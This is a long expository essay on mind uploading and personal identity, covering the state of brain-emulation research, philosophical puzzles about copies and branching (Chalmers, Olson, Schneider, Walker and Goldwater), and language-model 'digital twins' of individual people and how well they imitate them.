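| Musk: an approximate snapshot in a robot | Rough memories and personality | The body, and whatever the snapshot misses | A loose pattern view, with a rule for cases where the original is still alive |
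| Neuralink, Merge Labs and Subsense: devices that read or stimulate the brain | The living brain | Nothing by design | Any theory, until a device replaces working tissue |
| Altman: the merge | A place for humanity, or for its descendants | Not specified | None, since he does not promise that any individual will survive |

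## Scanning a brain and running a copy

Scan-and-copy uploading relies heavily on the pattern view, because only information passes from the brain to the computer. Engineers could run the same scan once or a thousand times, and if the scanning didn't kill the original person, that person would be alive as well. Most of the debate over whether anyone survives this kind of uploading is about how to judge cases with two candidates for being the same person.

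### From tissue to program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts while the brain is alive. Researchers record its neurons' activity, either with electrodes or by making active cells glow and filming them through a microscope. After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, remove it, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

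Programmers then build a model neuron for each real one and adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

The recordings matter because a connectome leaves a lot out. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or fast each synapse is, or how either neuron responds to a given current.

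Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing what goes on inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Moravec's eyeglasses computer, which learns to imitate you by watching you, would also be a simulation. Psychological theories of identity require an emulation for survival, because an invented memory isn't connected to anything you experienced.

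### How far the technology has come

The largest complete brain map is of a fruit fly. In September 2026, researchers at Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of an adult male's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, compared with 139,255 in the earlier FlyWire map of a female fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly.

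Researchers have already turned maps of fly brains into working models. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built about the simplest model possible. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still made correct predictions about the circuits flies use for feeding and grooming.

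In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected such a model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and searched for food. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives Eon's own figure of 91% accuracy, measured on a handful of behaviours. The model's connections never change, so the simulated fly can't learn or remember anything.

After the male map came out, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and some viewers worried that the flies were suffering. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement.

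The table compares the fly with other animals. Apart from the results already described, its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several individuals | Crawl realistically in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | The whole brain, with corrections still under way in 2025 | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
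| Fruit fly | 166,700 | The whole brain and nerve cord | Walk and groom in a simulated body |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce activity in small areas of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Run at full size, with wiring estimated from brain scans |

Zanichelli and colleagues scored the existing models of all these animals on ten dimensions, and none did well on every one.

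### What is missing for a human brain

The human sample in the table came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only the 104 that people had fully checked. Each took more than three and a half hours of expert time. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Imaging a whole brain within a decade would require around 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

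AI is making parts of brain mapping much cheaper. The latest tracing software has cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

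Getting from a map of a brain to a working copy may be harder. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's roughly 300 neurons since 1986. When researchers stimulated these neurons and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them, the signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. If a full wiring diagram doesn't reliably predict signals in a roundworm, one of a human brain is unlikely to be enough on its own to make a working copy.

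In small animals, researchers can learn how neurons behave by recording from most of them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. Modellers would therefore have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do. It is also unclear which details a faithful emulation needs. Hormones, particular proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons might all matter.

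Size is less of an obstacle. Lu and colleagues have run a model with 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,012 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time. They estimated its wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, so the model doesn't contain any person's memories.

In November 2026 Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even if it succeeds, a model that only learns to predict recordings would be a simulation of the brain, not an emulation.

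Mapping a brain's synapses currently requires slicing it up, so the first human uploads, if there are any, will probably destroy the original brain. A harmless scan that captures enough detail may never exist. Philosophers still discuss such a scan because it lets them ask who the upload is while the original person is alive to compare it with.

### Dave, BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers imagines that somebody uploaded a man called Dave yesterday without harming him. There are now two people who remember Dave's life. BioDave has the old brain and body, and DigiDave runs on a computer. Assume that DigiDave is conscious, since otherwise there is little reason to think Dave could survive as him. Chalmers uses the case to argue against destructive uploading:

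1. When the original brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The argument is valid, so anyone who hopes to survive a destructive scan has to reject one of the premises.

Chalmers supports the claim that BioDave is Dave by pointing out that BioDave seems to have a right to Dave's possessions and friends that DigiDave lacks. The natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave. This isn't very strong evidence, since a court might let BioDave keep the house simply because he lives there. A better reason is that BioDave has only undergone a harmless scan, which people survive. If BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't BioDave, then DigiDave isn't Dave.

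The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is created in the same way, from the same data and with the same program, whether or not the brain survives. The only difference is what happens to a body he is no longer connected to, and it would be odd if that determined who he is. Kurzweil reasons the same way about his copy, Ray 2, going from a case in which the original lives to one in which he dies.

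### The man left in the scanner

Schneider's Nautilus article uses a similar case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any time. A company called Immortex offers to scan his brain and load the result into an android. Jake signs his possessions over to the android and agrees that the "original copy" will live out its days in a colony on the moon. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. Afterwards he realises that the scan has worked, but he is still in his old body, with the tumour.

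If having Jake's pattern is enough to be Jake, then the man and the android are both Jake, but only one person can be. Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. She concludes that a pattern can't be sufficient for identity, although it may still be necessary, and suggests that identity also requires an unbroken path through space and time. When you walk from your door to the letterbox, for example, you pass through every point in between, and your whole life follows one continuous path in the same way. The man in the scanner has such a path, since he walks into the laboratory, walks out and flies to the moon. If the android were Jake, Jake's path would stop at the scanner and instantly continue somewhere else. So Schneider thinks that the man on the moon is Jake and that the android mistakenly believes it is Jake.

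If she is right, nobody can survive by being scanned, even if the scan destroys the original. An honest seller would have to tell customers that they were buying a replacement for themselves, and she expects that few people would buy one.

I find the story less decisive than it feels, because Sawyer tells this scene from the point of view of the man in the scanner. That man would be disappointed whichever theory of identity is true. The android presumably wakes up delighted, with an equally clear memory of lying down. Their different reactions show that there are now two people, but not which of them, if either, is the one who lay down.

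The requirement of an unbroken path is supposed to settle that, but it needs more support. A defender of uploading could reply that the signal carrying Jake's data did travel from the scanner to the android without a gap. Schneider would then have to insist that something physical make the journey, and her view would depend on the separate objection that people are material and can't travel as information. Olson also believes that uploading is impossible, but he says he can't understand Schneider and her co-author Corabi's argument that material things can't have gaps in their existence.

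### Why two copies cannot both be you

BioDave and the man in the scanner have an advantage over their copies because they kept their bodies. Olson's double-upload case removes that advantage. Technicians read the information from Dave's brain, destroy the brain, and send the data to two computers at once. The case requires only a second copy of the data, not a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed. The two people who wake up will be called East and West.

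Suppose East and West are both Dave. Identity is transitive, so East and West must be the same person. But an engineer could switch East off and leave West running, and one person can't be both switched off and running at the same time. So East and West can't both be Dave.

Transitivity doesn't rule out that one of them is Dave, or that Dave would survive if there were only one copy. Olson needs two more steps to reach those conclusions:

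- *Neither copy is Dave.* East and West got their memories from Dave in the same way, so nothing could make one of them Dave and not the other.
- *A single copy wouldn't be Dave either.* What happens to East is just what would happen to a lone upload, so if East isn't Dave, a lone upload isn't.

Defenders of uploading can challenge any part of this argument. Most often, they accept that neither East nor West is Dave but deny that anything follows about a single copy.

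### The rule against branching

This response relies on the non-branching clause that most psychological theorists add to their theory, which requires that nobody else be continuous with you at the same time. Olson cites Shoemaker and Parfit for this clause. It blocks his argument because Dave survives if there is one upload of him but not if there are two.

Olson's first complaint is that the clause is arbitrary. Starting West has no effect on East, who may be on another continent, so it is hard to see how doing so could stop East from being Dave. The only explanation given is that one thing would otherwise be two things, which shows why East and West can't both be Dave but not what ends Dave's life.

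Worse, the clause implies that you could cease to exist even if the scan is harmless. Suppose a machine reads your brain as gently as an MRI scanner would, and a computer starts running the result. Two people are now psychologically continuous with you, so under the clause neither of them is you, and no one else could be. The person who gets off the table, with your body and your undamaged brain, would be someone new with false memories of your life.

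Olson points out that Martians might be copying his brain now without his knowledge. If so, he could stop existing mid-sentence, and even the person who finished the sentence would not notice. Backups raise the same problem after an ordinary destructive upload. If a company runs one copy of Dave for a year and an employee then starts a second from the old file, the clause implies that the first copy was Dave for that year and stopped being Dave when the second started.

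I think this is enough to reject the clause as an account of who survives. Someone who cares about identity itself can't accept it, though Parfit can, because he thinks branching is about as good as ordinary survival.

The obvious fix is to make an exception when the original brain survives. You would then be the person who gets off the table, and the copy would be someone new. Olson agrees that this sounds right, but he asks why having the original brain should decide between two people who are both psychologically continuous with you. Psychological theorists who believe in uploading already accept that you can survive without any of your original matter. Olson suspects that the only reason for the exception is to avoid an embarrassing result.

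### The closest continuer

Nozick's closest-continuer theory gives a better answer to Olson's question. On this theory, you can survive without keeping the same brain, but keeping it can make one candidate closer to you than another. Chalmers applies the theory to uploading a person called Dave. If the scan destroys Dave's brain, the upload, DigiDave, is his closest continuer, so Dave survives as DigiDave, provided an upload is close enough to count. If the scan is harmless, BioDave, who still has the original brain, is closer, so Dave is BioDave. If the brain is destroyed and there are two equally good copies, they tie and Dave is neither.

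These verdicts match what many people would say about each case separately, and they give defenders of uploading a reason to reject Chalmers's second premise. But they make DigiDave's identity depend on what happened to somebody else. Suppose the clinic meant to destroy Dave's brain, and DigiDave wakes up and phones Dave's wife. She is talking to her husband if the clinic's machine worked, but to someone else if it jammed and BioDave survived, even though DigiDave's voice and thoughts are the same in both cases.

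The theory also gives anyone who hopes to live on as an upload a strange reason to want their brain destroyed. If Dave keeps his brain alive as a precaution, the person in the computer won't be him.

Delays cause further trouble for the closest-continuer theory. Chalmers describes technicians making a series of uploads from a preserved brain and later reviving the brain itself. Before the revival, the closest continuer was presumably an upload. Afterwards, a defender of the theory has to say either that the person moved from the computer back into the brain or that the brain woke up too late to count. Choosing between these answers requires deciding when to compare the candidates, not just which is closer.

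### Accepting both copies

Someone who dislikes all these conditions could say that Dave survives twice. Michael Cerullo defends a view like this, called branching identity, on which one person can continue as several later people. On his view, BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave, even when they are alive at the same time, so he can reject Chalmers's first premise.

Branching identity requires giving up a standard principle of logic, often called Leibniz's law, that identical things share all their properties. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, then anything true of Twain is true of Clemens. Say that at noon today BioDave is hungry and DigiDave isn't. If both of them are Dave, the principle implies that Dave is both hungry and not hungry at noon, which is a contradiction.

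That also removes the usual reason for thinking identity is transitive. The usual argument is that if East is Dave, and Dave has the property of being identical to West, then East must have that property too, because identical things share all their properties.

Without this principle, identity is much less useful. When a court establishes that the woman in the dock is the woman who signed the contract, the principle lets it conclude that the woman in the dock signed the contract. A defender of branching identity could preserve most ordinary reasoning by allowing exceptions only for what happens after a branching. Both copies would then inherit Dave's past and his promises, but not each other's later moods and actions. But a relation that links one earlier person to several distinct later people looks more like descent than identity. If so, "Dave survives as both" would be true only in a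 looser sense of "survives".

Chalmers thinks defenders of uploading should accept the looser sense. On this reply, a harmless scan is like dividing a brain between two bodies. Dave isn't identical to either of the resulting people, but his relation to each matters as much as identity would. Chalmers finds it awkward to say whether DigiDave then has the same rights as BioDave. If he does, it is hard to explain why only one of them should keep the house. David Lewis avoided the loss of identity by holding that in such cases there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split.

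### The verdict under each theory

On animalism and the brain view, you die in a destructive scan and survive a harmless one, however many copies are made. Scanning may harm an animal or a brain, but it doesn't turn either into data and move it. Olson observes that you couldn't point to a computer and say that it was once an embryo. Psychological theorists who think only a working brain can provide the right kind of continuity will reach the same conclusions about survival.

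On a further-fact view that identifies you by your soul, you might or might not move to the computer after a destructive scan, and the upload would claim to be you either way. After a harmless scan, your soul would presumably stay with your living body. Exactly one of two equal copies could be you on this view, because the fact that decides between them needn't be physical or psychological.

If the pattern view is taken literally, East and West are one person, just as Moravec's sentence is one sentence even when it is printed in many books. This avoids Olson's contradiction, because there is still only one pattern. It also means that neither of the two running programs is itself a person, and it is doubtful that a pattern could think or feel anything.

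The table assumes that uploads can be conscious and that a scan captures enough detail to preserve someone's psychology.

| Theory | Destructive scan, one copy | Destructive scan, two copies | Harmless scan, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, with the non-branching clause | You are the upload, if a scan is the right kind of cause | You cease to exist | You cease to exist |
| The same, with an exception for a surviving brain | You are the upload | You cease to exist | You are the person with your body |
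| Pattern view, taken literally | You are in the computer | You are in both computers | You are in both the body and the computer |
| Cerullo's branching identity | You are the upload | You are both uploads | You are both people |
| Closest-continuer theory | You are the upload, if it is close enough | You cease to exist, because the copies tie | You are the person with your body |
| Animalism | You die | You die | You are the person with your body |
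| Brain view | You die | You die | You are the person with your body |
| Further-fact view | Unknown | At most one copy is you, and nobody can tell which | Probably the person with your body, but nobody can tell |
| No-self view | Nobody survives | Nobody survives | Nobody survives |

The difference between the first and second columns matters to anyone considering a destructive scan. Under the psychological and closest-continuer theories on which a person survives as a single upload, the person does not survive if there is a second copy. A customer who accepts one of these theories would need a guarantee that nobody will ever run the file twice, even though files are easy to copy.

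### What the duplication test leaves undecided

The test shows that having your pattern isn't enough to make someone you. East and West both have Dave's pattern, but at most one of them could be Dave. This refutes the simplest argument for uploading, that you will wake up in the computer because it will have your pattern. Promoters have to add a condition to the theory, change what "you" refers to, or give up a principle of logic.

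Olson's argument doesn't show that a destructive scan with a single copy would kill you unless it assumes that your survival can't depend on whether there is a rival candidate for being you. This assumption also causes trouble outside uploading. If a person's two hemispheres were working in different skulls, each might be doing what it does when it is the only one left, so a defender of the brain view also has to explain why a rival matters. Schneider's unbroken path doesn't help here, since both hemispheres have one.

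Olson thinks that uploading fails because people are material things, and that it would fail even if nobody could ever make a second copy. He sees the trouble with copies as only a symptom of this. He also concedes that a branching case would be much harder to construct if technicians moved a person into a computer a little at a time.

Chalmers doesn't think the argument from non-destructive uploading settles whether a person survives being uploaded. He leans towards thinking he would survive a destructive scan, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before having one.

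## Whether a person can be sent or rebuilt as information

The trouble with copies would disappear if engineers could run each file only once, but Olson's main objection to uploading would remain. It concerns what people are made of:

1. You are a material thing, made up entirely of matter.
2. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once.
3. Scan-and-copy uploading puts none of your matter in the computer.
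4. So the person in the computer isn't you.

Olson supports the first premise by noting that we can see and touch one another, which would be hard to explain if we were immaterial. The second premise allows for a lot of change, since a living body replaces most of its atoms, and rules out only a complete and sudden break. Olson points out that nobody could send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. You could telegraph a full description of a dog, and somebody at the other end might build a matching one, but the original dog would still be with you. Mailing a hard drive containing the description would move some matter, but none that had ever been part of the dog.

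If the argument is right that no organism or brain can travel as data, then anyone who will be able to upload, even decades from now, is neither an organism nor a brain today. So a believer in uploading can't say that people are animals now and will become software later.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, compares uploading to sending a fax. A fax machine scans the marks on a page and sends instructions for reproducing them to a second machine, which prints them on a different sheet while the original stays where it is. If the comparison is right, uploading could send a person somewhere only if the person were like the text rather than the page.

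One of the main supports for uploading is the belief that a person goes wherever their mind goes. People tend to conclude this when they imagine the soul of Locke's prince entering the cobbler's body, or surgeons moving a brain into another skull. Goldwater points out that in both stories something carries the memories across, as the post carries a letter. This weakens the support for uploading, because someone can accept that the person moves in both stories and still deny that anyone could survive being sent as information alone, like a fax. Shoemaker's machine does transfer only information, since it reads one brain and writes its contents into another. According to Goldwater, Shoemaker conceded that he could not reconcile survival in that case with the idea that a mind is an individual substance.

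Philosophers are split over whether a person can survive being sent as information. Parfit's teletransporter scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and radios the data to Mars, where another machine builds a duplicate out of new matter. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. Supporters of a psychological theory, which ties a person's survival to the continuity of their mind, favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%.

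### Gaps in a person's existence

Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi argued in 2012 that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't have such gaps. Suppose a clinic in Sydney scans and destroys your brain in January, and a computer in Boston starts running the scan as a program in June. In March there is only a file in storage, and nobody is thinking. If the person in Boston is you, you stopped existing for five months and started again on another continent.

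Material things may be able to stop existing and then exist again, or move from one place to another without crossing the space between. A watchmaker can take a watch apart, leave the pieces in a tray for a week and reassemble them into the same watch, although arguably the watch didn't exist while it was in pieces. A government can move a university to another town by decree, without the university passing through the places in between.

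Corabi and Schneider could reply that a university, unlike a human being, is partly a legal arrangement, and that the pieces of the watch existed all week. Both replies are reasonable, but the one about the watch implies that a gap can be harmless if the same matter exists before and after it. The objection to uploading would then be that it transfers no matter, which is Olson's argument. Olson suspects that if gaps are impossible, it is because a material thing has to cause its own continued existence, a requirement he calls immanent causation.

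Freezing a brain poses less of a problem with gaps, because the brain still exists while frozen. Chalmers finds it natural to compare being revived from a preserved brain to waking from a long coma. A defender of the brain view would have to allow for a long pause in the brain's activity, but not for a break in its existence.

Anyone who hopes to travel as information can answer Olson by denying either that people are material things or that a material thing has to keep some of its matter from one moment to the next.

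### Persons as patterns

Defenders of the pattern view deny that people are material things. To explain uploading, they have to mean this literally and hold that a person *is* a pattern, and so goes wherever the pattern goes. Everybody can agree that a person *has* a pattern, as a teapot does, and animalists can agree that being a person depends on having the right one, but neither claim explains how a person could get into a computer.

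Olson thinks a pattern in this sense would have to be a universal, a property that many things can share. For example, all copies of *Moby-Dick* in the original English share a pattern of words. Olson has two objections to the idea that a person could be a universal.

One of Olson's objections to the view that a person is a pattern is that a human body has many patterns at once, including the present position of its limbs and the flow of material through its gut. If a person is a pattern, then one of these patterns can think and the others can't, and Olson has no idea what could make the difference. Saying that being conscious is a matter of having a certain pattern doesn't help, because the human animal has the pattern. The animal would then be conscious, and animals can't be data.

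His other objection is that universals don't change. When you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs lose one pattern and gain another, but squareness itself doesn't become round. You change whenever you fall asleep or wake up, so you can't be a universal, although you may well be a particular thing that has one.

Goldwater agrees with Olson that only abstract objects could travel as information. He takes no stand on whether people are abstract, but thinks the objections to that view are not decisive. An author can revise a novel itself, not just a copy of it, so some abstract objects seem to change. Not knowing exactly which pattern a person is may be no worse a problem than not knowing exactly which atoms make up a material person. Someone who believes they are an immaterial soul can still truly say "I can run fast", although their body does the running. Similarly, a person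 who was a pattern might think indirectly, because some brain or computer with that pattern does the thinking.

The reply about novels is harder to defend once there are two copies. Suppose East and West, the two uploads of Dave, are one pattern, and a year later East has learned Spanish and West hasn't. If the pattern has changed, it has changed in two incompatible ways. If East and West now have different patterns, at least one of them is no longer the pattern that was Dave. And if learning Spanish gives someone a new pattern, ordinary people become somebody else when they learn a language. A defender needs a pattern that allows for a lifetime of change, and it is hard to see how to specify one without going back to psychological continuity.

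The indirect account of thinking is weaker still. A soul may depend on its body for running, but it can at least do its own thinking. If a brain or computer does all of a pattern's thinking, it would be simpler to call the brain or computer the thinker.

### Types and tokens

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends a compromise based on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If "the" appears about twenty times on a printed page, those are twenty tokens of one type, the English word "the". Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* was a token and is long lost, but the play is a type and can still be read.

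Walker applies the distinction between types and tokens to people. If a machine destroys his body and makes a thousand replicas, the original token is gone and a thousand new tokens exist. The type, Mark Walker, survives in all of them, so nobody has to choose between the replicas or explain how one thing could be a thousand things. Walker thinks theories based on the body are right about tokens and psychological theories are right about types.

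Walker admits that your token does not survive uploading, but he thinks uploading can be worth that loss. In his main example, aliens who can see the future tell you that within twelve hours you will have a massive stroke that will destroy many of your memories and dull your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can build a replica of you with healthy arteries, on the condition that only one of you lives. Most of the people Walker asked would rather the replica survived. He takes this to show that the replica preserves more of what is essential to them than the original would after the stroke.

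People might choose the replica for other reasons, such as sparing their families or getting a book finished. Walker tries to exclude these by stipulating that the person choosing is entirely selfish and would rather live with the effects of the stroke than die. But a stipulation about an imaginary chooser doesn't establish why real people answered as they did. Walker also grants that some people who tie identity to the body won't be convinced.

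In his second example, scientists discover that an alien machine has been replacing everybody's body with a duplicate every night to protect them from radiation. Few people would conclude that they were born this morning and that their children belong to somebody else. This is a better argument because it concerns what people believe about themselves rather than what they would choose. Still, they might go on as before only because they had no other way to live.

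*Hamlet* is also a convenient comparison because not all works of art survive copying as plays do. Goldwater observes that a novelist would be content if a novel were reprinted and every earlier copy lost, but a painter would not feel the same about a painting. Scanning a novel into Google Books preserves the novel, while an online picture of a painting preserves only the picture. Goldwater explains the difference by saying that novels are abstract objects and paintings are particular ones. We normally treat people like paintings, and would regard even an atom-for-atom duplicate of your sister as an impostor. Walker needs a reason to class people with plays instead, and most of that reason has to come from his stroke example.

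Walker's account also leaves it unclear whether a customer survives. The one who signs the contract, lies down in the scanner and feels nervous is a token, and Walker accepts that the token dies. The type that the customer exemplifies continues, but this is survival in the strict sense only if the customer was that type all along.

### Statues and clay

Defenders of the constitution view accept that people are material things. They compare a person to a statue, and the animal that makes up the person to the statue's clay. Squashing the clay destroys the statue but not the lump, while giving the statue a new arm leaves the same statue made of a different lump. Similarly, a human animal might constitute a person now, and part of a computer might constitute that person later. Olson says that Shoemaker and Lynne Rudder Baker both believe that an animal constitutes each of us and that we could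 survive a complete change of matter.

The comparison with a statue doesn't explain the jump. A statue that gets a new arm keeps most of its old clay. If a sculptor scanned it, ground it to dust and printed the same shape in fresh clay in another city, most people would say that the original was lost and the new statue was a replica. A constitution theorist can answer that people, unlike statues, last as long as their psychology does, whatever matter they are made of. But Olson denies this, and someone who believed it could say it without mentioning constitution.

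Goldwater applies the idea to a faxed letter. If the letter were a material thing that the paper constitutes, then during transmission it would consist of an electrical signal or radio waves. It would become invisible and almost weightless, travel at close to the speed of light, and then turn back into paper. It would also still be lying in the first machine. Material things don't behave like that. They can change their parts one after another, but they can't leave them all behind at once. It is therefore easier to suppose that the letter that travelled was an abstract object from the start.

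The view also doesn't solve the problem of copies. If part of a computer in East's laboratory could constitute Dave, so could part of a computer in West's laboratory, and Dave would again be two people.

Neither Olson nor Goldwater proves that material things must keep some of their matter. The principle is a generalisation from stones, dogs and letters, and a defender of uploading could insist that people are an exception. But they would then need to explain why people are an exception, and the comparison with statues doesn't provide that explanation.

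### People as series of temporal parts

Olson thinks the best defence of uploading may come from a theory about how things exist in time. On this theory, your childhood and adolescence are parts of you, called temporal parts, just as the stretches of a road in different counties are parts of the road. Defenders of the theory often add that any collection of things makes up a further thing. On that view, to use Olson's example, there is an object composed of Barry Manilow's nose, Plato's fourth year and Yugoslavia.

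If both principles are true, a material thing can easily jump. There is an object that consists of you until midnight tonight and of your laptop from then on. No matter passes between you and the laptop at midnight, but the object exists both before and after. If your laptop could think, this object would be a conscious being that moved from a human body to a computer.

The theory also makes sense of David Lewis's claim that branching involves two people from the start. When technicians upload Dave twice, one person consists of Dave's life up to the scan followed by East's, and the other of the same early life followed by West's. They are like two railway lines that share a track out of a city and then diverge. Both remember Dave's childhood correctly, and the theory doesn't require one thing to be two things.

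Oddly, this means that the number of people in Dave's chair this morning depends on how many times somebody runs his file next year. A defender can reply that we normally count the temporal parts in front of us, and the chair contains only one, just as someone standing where several railway lines share a track sees only one track.

Olson objects that the theory allows these jumping objects too easily. The same principles imply that there is an object made up of Olson until midnight and of you afterwards. If he were going to be shot at dawn, it would be no comfort to him that this object would survive. Goldwater uses Lewis's example of an object made up of the early parts of a trout and the later parts of a turkey. On the theory this object exists, but no trout has turned into a turkey. So something certainly goes from your body to the computer, but the theory doesn't settle whether that thing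 is a person.

A defender therefore has to say what joins temporal parts into one person. Psychological continuity is the obvious candidate, but the dispute is about whether it can join a human body's temporal parts to a computer's. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) suggests that two temporal parts belong to one person only if the earlier one has a selfish reason to care about the later one. He doubts that uploads meet this condition, though he isn't very confident. He also asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us into a computer.

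*Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (Brenner, 2024) considers other things that an uploaded person might be, including an immaterial soul, a physical part of a computer and a simulated object, and finds problems with each. Brenner also doubts that copying someone's mental states could move that person into a computer, whatever people turn out to be. A soul, for example, could perhaps move from one body to another, but it would be a particular thing in one place at a time, and scanning a brain would not make it follow the data.

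### Rebuilding someone from records

Reconstruction from records does not require a brain scan. Chalmers asks whether a working equivalent of Einstein's mind, rebuilt from surviving records, would be Einstein. An optimist would say it is as if Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say the result is at best a copy of him.

Chalmers expects people's views on whether a person rebuilt from records has survived to match their views on ordinary uploading. If the records are brain scans, reconstruction is uploading after a delay. Someone who thinks people survive a harmless scan, perhaps by branching, should think that Einstein, rebuilt this way, is alive again. A closest-continuer theorist might agree, since Einstein's body is gone and can't be the closer continuer. Someone who thinks no upload is ever the original will say Einstein is still dead. Chalmers finds it plausible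 that much the same options apply to other kinds of record.

But other records, such as letters, differ from scans in a way that matters to psychological theorists, who require the new mind's states to depend causally on the old one's. Suppose Einstein described a holiday in a letter, and an AI uses the letter to give the new mind a memory of it. That memory comes from Einstein's own, though by an unusual route. If the AI then fills in the breakfasts from what it knows about Swiss hotels, those memories come from other people, even if they happen to be accurate.

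A reconstruction of Einstein from records such as letters and videos would be partly connected to him and partly an educated guess. It would probably fall well short of strong connectedness, because most of what anyone remembers from yesterday is never recorded. Better records would narrow that gap, but better guesses would only make the reconstruction more like Einstein without connecting it to him.

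Animalists and defenders of the brain view don't need to examine the records, because neither Einstein's body nor his brain starts working again.

Someone would also need a reason to rebuild a person, and Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to rebuild everyone who ever lived. His own strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that they will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

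### The original and the replica

Olson imagines a case that requires only one computer and a perfect record of a brain. Someone scanned the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951, and two societies have copies of the scan. The British Wittgenstein Society has many questions about his work, but its members think he suffered enough for philosophy in his lifetime, so they want to question a replica and leave the real man in peace. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract foreign visitors.

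Both societies would load the same data into the same kind of machine. If that brings Wittgenstein back, the British revive him even if they don't want to. If it produces only a replica, the Austrians can't get anything better. Olson concludes that belief in uploading removes the difference between reviving a person and copying one, although there obviously is a difference. A perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone made this morning would not be the stone carved in the second century BC.

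Each theory that allows uploading can address this, but with a drawback. On the pattern view, both societies end up with Wittgenstein himself, because he is present in anything that has his pattern, and nobody could make a mere replica of a person. On the temporal-parts theory, the computer contains two thinking beings, one that was born in 1889 and wrote the *Tractatus* and another that began this morning. Whether the Austrians have revived Wittgenstein then depends on which of these beings we call a person, and Olson says this is a question about how we use the word.

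The rule against branching has the strangest consequence. If only the British run the scan, the only continuer is Wittgenstein, so they ask him the questions they meant to spare him. They could protect him by persuading the Austrians to switch on their machine at the same moment, because then neither result would be him.

A psychological theorist could accept that the British plan to build a replica of Wittgenstein is impossible. On this view, a being whose mind comes from Wittgenstein's in the right way is Wittgenstein, whatever the engineers intended, and a replica would have to come about in some other way, such as by coincidence. This is consistent, but the theorist has to give up the ordinary idea that you can copy something by recording it carefully and building another one. We keep that idea for stones and paintings, so the theorist needs to explain why people are different.

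### Language models that imitate particular people

Researchers already use language models to build rough likenesses of living people from records. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model that is built from one person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would. It also points out that every such twin is incomplete, because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

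*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a common test that uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset of survey answers from more than two thousand people. Researchers can give a model one person's answers to 500 questions and ask it to predict that person's answers to 88 others, which cover 17 tasks. The paper's own test has 600 cases. Each includes the person's answers from two rounds of the survey, and the researchers score the model against each round separately.

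High scores on this kind of test can mislead. If most people rate their own sociability at about three out of five, a model that answers "three" for everybody will have a low average error without imitating anyone in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, published in November 2026, checked for this by having models fill in personality questionnaires on behalf of particular people, using either text the person had written or the person's actual scores on five broad personality traits. The researchers then compared the models' errors with those of predictions that ignored the individual.

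Many of the models gave answers close to the population average, or to what they would have given for anyone. The clearest signs of real imitation came from a few combinations of model and trait. GPT-4 did best, but its success was limited. It dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

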